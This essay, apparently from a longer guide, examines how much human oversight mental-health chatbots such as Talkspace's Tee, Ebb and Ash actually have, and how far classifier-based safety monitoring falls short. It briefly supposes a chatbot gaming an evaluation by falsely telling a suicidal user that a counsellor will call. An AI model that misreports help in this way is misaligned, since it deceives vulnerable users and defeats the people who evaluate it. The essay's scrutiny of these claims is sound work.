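In June 2026, Talkspace launched Tee, a $19.99-a-month chatbot for adults. The company says Tee can't diagnose, so it shouldn't tell Anna that she has "mild depression". But it could still influence whether she sees a doctor, because she might feel better after talking to it and decide to wait.

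Talkspace has described the human oversight of Tee in several ways:

- Talkspace (2026) announced "real-time oversight by licensed clinicians" and immediate intervention by a therapist as needed.
- The product page, Talkspace's *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, tells users that "there is no real-time human monitoring of your conversations".
- In a help article, Talkspace's *Is Tee Safe, Secure, and Confidential?*, the company describes the platform as "actively monitored by licensed mental health professionals".
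- In another, Talkspace's *How Is Tee Different From Therapy and Other AI Chatbots?*, clinicians "review accounts for safety and fit" and may step in.
- Monika Dargis, the company's head of clinical operations, spoke of "clinician-in-the-loop oversight" in Tom's Guide's *'Raising the standard'*.

These descriptions make most sense together if software monitors the conversations and clinicians review what it flags. An article by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this reading. When Tee detects a risk, a live clinician decides whether to intervene, for example by scheduling a therapy appointment, arranging emergency care or, in extreme cases, sending the police to check on the user. Calling this escalation process "real-time oversight" could easily mislead someone who hasn't seen the product page. The Talkspace page already included the warning in June, soon after the announcement, so the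 two statements are from the same period.

When Tee raises an alert, the clinician seems to have real causal power. Talkspace's *What Is Informed Consent?* states that users agree to provide emergency contact details as needed. Its *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 10 November, also allows the company to disclose information without permission to protect someone who expresses thoughts of self-harm.

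It is less clear how reliably a clinician gets involved. Talkspace's product page promises that a clinician "will be alerted" if anything indicates that the user might need more help. But Talkspace's *Does Tee Offer Emergency or Crisis Help?* says that Tee "may" lock the chat, alert a supervising clinician and refer the user to crisis resources if it detects severe risk. Neither statement gives the clinicians' hours, their response times or how many users each one covers.

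The account reviews could matter more to Anna, since she would probably never trigger an alert. A clinician who phoned every new user and asked about recent life events would learn about the birth, but one who only checked that the sign-up form was complete would not. "Safety and fit" could describe either kind of review, so the depth of these reviews is unverified.

Tee can also act without a clinician. People complete a self-harm questionnaire before using it, and Tee may block those who indicate that they may be in crisis and show them emergency resources. If no clinician sees the answers, only the software determines whether that person can talk to it. The Therabot team instead let the chatbot continue the conversation while staff tried to reach the user. No trial has compared the two approaches.

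If Anna already had a Talkspace therapist, that therapist wouldn't see her conversations with Tee. This protects her privacy, but it leaves out the clinician who knows her best. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* describes a different arrangement for an AI coach that clients use alongside therapy. Nobody monitors those chats live either, but if the software detects a possible safety risk, it blocks the conversation and alerts the client's own therapist. The therapist can read the chat, compare it with what the client has said in sessions, and decide whether to restore access. However, the alert appears in an online portal, so the therapist may not see it until they log in.

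It is hard to judge from outside whether a company's intentions are fitting, but ownership gives some clues. Talkspace sells therapy. Universal Health Services, a hospital company with more than 300 inpatient psychiatric facilities, recently bought it for about $835 million, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*. The clinicians who decide whether a Tee user needs more care therefore work for a group that earns money from providing it, which could lead to unnecessary referrals. But the group also has less reason to keep people on a chatbot than a company that sells only a chatbot.

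Anyone assessing a product should keep dated copies of such pages, because the wording changes. In June, Talkspace told users that American health privacy law protected their conversations with Tee just as it would protect those with a therapist or doctor. By August, the company claimed on its product page only that Tee's conversations "were designed to be compliant" with the law's rules.

### ChatGPT, Ebb and Ash

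ChatGPT can influence almost any decision about care, and the user usually decides alone. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) report in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* that ChatGPT looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and directs users to a crisis line in their country. It also suggests taking a break during long conversations. These safeguards are automated and can work badly. In the Mount Sinai test, for example, ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared erratically. It is unverified whether or when a person at OpenAI would read a flagged conversation.

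Headspace's Ebb mainly helps users reflect and suggests exercises from the company's app. Headspace uses an algorithm to identify people with critical concerns, such as thoughts of self-harm, then enables "rapid access to appropriate resources". Headspace tells employers that Ebb guides people at risk towards crisis support such as the 988 line, and that the company never shares conversations with employers or coaches. Ebb's safety design also includes flagging and reviewing high-risk messages, but it is unverified whether a person reviews them and could contact the user.

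Ebb also has a 30-minute limit, which Headspace's chief clinical officer says is meant to prevent dependency, according to Hindustan Times. This is a form of human control because people set the limit before the conversation began and the chatbot can't talk a user out of it. However, the limit doesn't prevent or correct wrong answers during the conversation.

The procedure gives a different result for Headspace's AI triage. Headspace announced that conversational AI would assess employees' needs, symptoms and risk factors, and that from January 2026 AI triage would route them to the right level of care. An employee can stop doing a breathing exercise Ebb suggested if it doesn't help, but if the triage sends her to self-help content when she needs a therapist, she may never learn that the routing was wrong. An employer should therefore ask whether a clinician checks the routing before it takes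 effect, and whether employees can go straight to a therapist.

Slingshot AI released its product Ash in 2025. Derrick Hull, the company's founding clinical lead, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that Ash can flag people who are in crisis or experiencing delusions for the company's clinicians to review. His statement is more than a year old, and whether Ash still works this way is unverified.

Slingshot has at least published some useful numbers. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that the company examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model flagged 800 of them as showing a high risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash's built-in safety classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged 80 to be high-risk. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of those 80, which left three failures, or 0.38% of the 800.

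That is a good result for Ash's replies, but it doesn't measure human control. The 80 high-risk conversations that the classifier missed are more relevant. If all 456 conversations it detected were truly high-risk, it missed 80 of 536, or about 15%. If clinicians depend on the classifier for alerts, they wouldn't have known about those 80 at the time, however well Ash replied. The count also leaves out any dangerous conversation outside the 800.

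Other research on Ash measures whether it helps. ClearHealthCosts (2026) cites a study of 300 users by the company and New York University researchers, in which anxiety, depression and loneliness improved. Even if Ash caused these improvements, they wouldn't show that anybody is available when it makes a mistake.

| Product | Decision at stake | Who may see the conversation | What they can do | Unverified |
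|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whether and how soon to seek care | Unverified | Unverified, though software offers crisis lines and breaks | Any human review of flagged chats, including its speed and hours |
| Tee | Whether talking to software is enough | A clinician, after software flags a risk | Refer the user, arrange emergency care or send the police | Hours, response times, users per clinician, missed cases and depth of account reviews |
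| Ebb | How to cope with everyday problems | Unverified | Unverified, though software directs users to crisis lines | Whether a person reviews high-risk messages and can contact the user |
| Headspace's triage | What level of care an employee gets | Unverified | Unverified | Whether a clinician checks the routing before it takes effect |
| Ash | Whether to manage without a therapist | A clinician, after software flags a crisis or delusions, as of 2025 | Unverified | Current arrangements, hours, response times and powers |

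All four chatbots appear to operate autonomously in ordinary conversations. Tee has the best-documented way of bringing in a clinician, but like the others it depends on software to detect danger. If Anna told any of them about her poor sleep and low mood without mentioning the birth, she would probably get a kind, sensible reply that no clinician would read.

### Signs that can mislead

**"Clinician-designed".** Clinicians can improve a chatbot a lot before it reaches users. Slingshot's clinical team writes responses to help train Ash's model, according to Tech Brew (2025), and Talkspace's *What Is Tee?* describes clinical experts overseeing Tee's development. Their work may benefit every user, but it doesn't mean a clinician will see Anna's conversation. Phrases such as "clinical oversight" are especially easy to misread because they could refer to the design, the alerts or the conversations.

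**A disclaimer.** Talkspace warns that Tee may give inaccurate answers and that people shouldn't use it in a crisis. Headspace tells users that Ebb is not a substitute for treatment. These warnings are honest about a product's limits, and a careful user may act on them. But users must still recognise when those limits apply, which can be hard for someone who is becoming seriously ill. One expert interviewed by Cooper and colleagues compared warnings to nutrition labels, which don't stop people from eating biscuits and crisps.

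A crisis hotline link can save a life, because it leads to a trained person who doesn't work for the chatbot company. But the user has to make the call, and if the user closes the link, the company may do nothing more. The person who answers hasn't seen the conversation and can't correct the chatbot's advice. If the link appears only when the software detects a crisis, it doesn't help users whose danger the software misses.

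**A human available on request.** A person can provide what the chatbot lacks, including independent information and disagreement. Tee can direct users to sign up for Talkspace therapy, often with a same-day appointment. But Anna has to realise that she needs a person, and the app may be why she doesn't. The therapist also starts without a record of her conversations with Tee, and therapy may cost extra. Access to a human on request is therefore a good sign for people who know they want help, but it doesn't protect people who have been falsely reassured.

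A hotline and a therapist on request are both more useful if the product offers them to everyone from the start. Anna's app could put a "talk to a nurse" button next to every assessment, list the topics the assessment didn't cover, and let the nurse see Anna's answers if Anna agreed. Anna might still ignore the button, but she wouldn't need to be in a recognised crisis to find it.

### Does the promise match the duty?

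How much human control a product needs depends partly on what the company promises. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, and analysed more than 100 American policy documents. They compare AI wellbeing tools to four familiar products and services.

| The tool is like | What it promises | What its maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| A nutritional supplement | To help generally healthy people, without guaranteed results | Include something proven to help, describe it honestly and discourage people from using it instead of care |
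| A yoga instructor | General improvement through guided practice, without guaranteed results | Be honest about the limits and prevent the same misuse |
| An over-the-counter drug | Relief for people with particular symptoms | Show that the tool is safe and effective for them |
| A primary care provider | Effective help for particular conditions | Deliver it, or make sure the person reaches other care |

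The last row requires the most human control. A doctor whose treatment fails must try another or refer the patient, and can't discharge a suicidal patient and give them only a phone number. A company that promises the same kind of care from a chatbot needs people who can take over from it.

Companies sometimes promise more than they take responsibility for providing. The title of Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) suggests that Ash offers treatment. Yet Healthcare Brew reported soon afterwards that Ash is mainly for people without clinical-level disorders and won't try to recommend treatment. A depressed person who reads that title could reasonably expect clinical care and get general wellness support instead.

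Tee has a similar mismatch. Talkspace says that Tee doesn't diagnose or treat, which fits the supplement or the yoga instructor. But the company also tells users that a licensed clinician supervises their sessions and that their communications are confidential records, similar to those of a therapeutic relationship. Users who believe this may reasonably assume that the clinician would notice if they were getting worse.

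The experts thought that supplement-like tools were most dangerous when people used them in place of clinical care or human company. Anna's app could give harmless advice about sleep and still harm her if it kept her from seeing a doctor. An outsider judging such a product should look for evidence that it sends people elsewhere when they need more help, even though the company may lose a subscriber.

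Clinicians in the study also regarded a proper suicide risk assessment and a guaranteed referral as "non-negotiable". They thought a tool should do more than ask about suicidal thoughts.

The experts disagreed about how much risk is acceptable in a useful tool. A psychiatric nurse compared the question to prescribing lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one in 1,000 patients. Many patients accept that risk for the benefit, but the nurse discusses it with them first and can stop the drug if a rash appears. A chatbot user may have nobody to explain the risk or step in if something goes wrong. Other experts doubted that benefits to most people could justify even one death.

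Cooper and colleagues didn't interview patients or users, and their analogies don't prove how any product performs. The analogies are most useful for spotting differences between a product's advertising and its small print.

### What evaluation tools measure

Published evaluations can save an outsider some work, but most of them measure something other than human control.

The American Psychiatric Association's app evaluation model helps clinicians and patients choose an app. It covers the app's background and accessibility, privacy and safety, clinical foundation, ease of use, and whether its data can support treatment. The question most relevant to human control is whether the app can respond to potential harm, but an app with a hotline link and nobody on duty might still get credit for it. The questions about data are also useful, since an app that lets Anna share her answers with her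 doctor makes independent checking easier. The model doesn't establish who reads a conversation, how soon they read it, or what authority they have.

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. Software simulates users who differ in their level of risk and how they disclose it, and language models rate the chatbot's replies. In a validation study, the ratings were stable across judging models, but clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were. The test can compare many chatbots quickly and cheaply, but it rates only the conversation. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score by telling a suicidal user that a counsellor will call, even if the company employs no counsellors.

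Recommendations from researchers can leave the same gap. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion*, a study of Ebb, concludes that minimum safeguards should include clear labelling, detecting risk and flagging the need for escalation. But a flag is useful only if someone receives it and can act on it. Cooper and colleagues come closer to closing the gap by asking how well a tool refers suicidal users to clinical care and keeps them safe throughout the process. To answer that properly, a company would have to track what happens to people after the conversation ends.

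Common Sense Media's crisis simulations are the nearest thing to a test of human control, because they checked whether a person phoned. The organisation, which concentrates on young people, had already rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unacceptable for supporting teenagers' mental health, and it found that consumer apps made for mental health were often just as unsafe (Common Sense Media, 2026). The school apps' success may be hard to repeat with adults, because a school has a guardian's number, while an adult who lives alone may not have given the company anyone to call.

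An employer or health service that buys a chatbot could require similar tests in its contract. With the company's consent, it could simulate crises at random hours, including weekends, and measure how long a person takes to make contact. It should also include less obvious cases, such as a tired new mother who says she is fine, to find out whether anyone notices a problem that doesn't set off an alarm.
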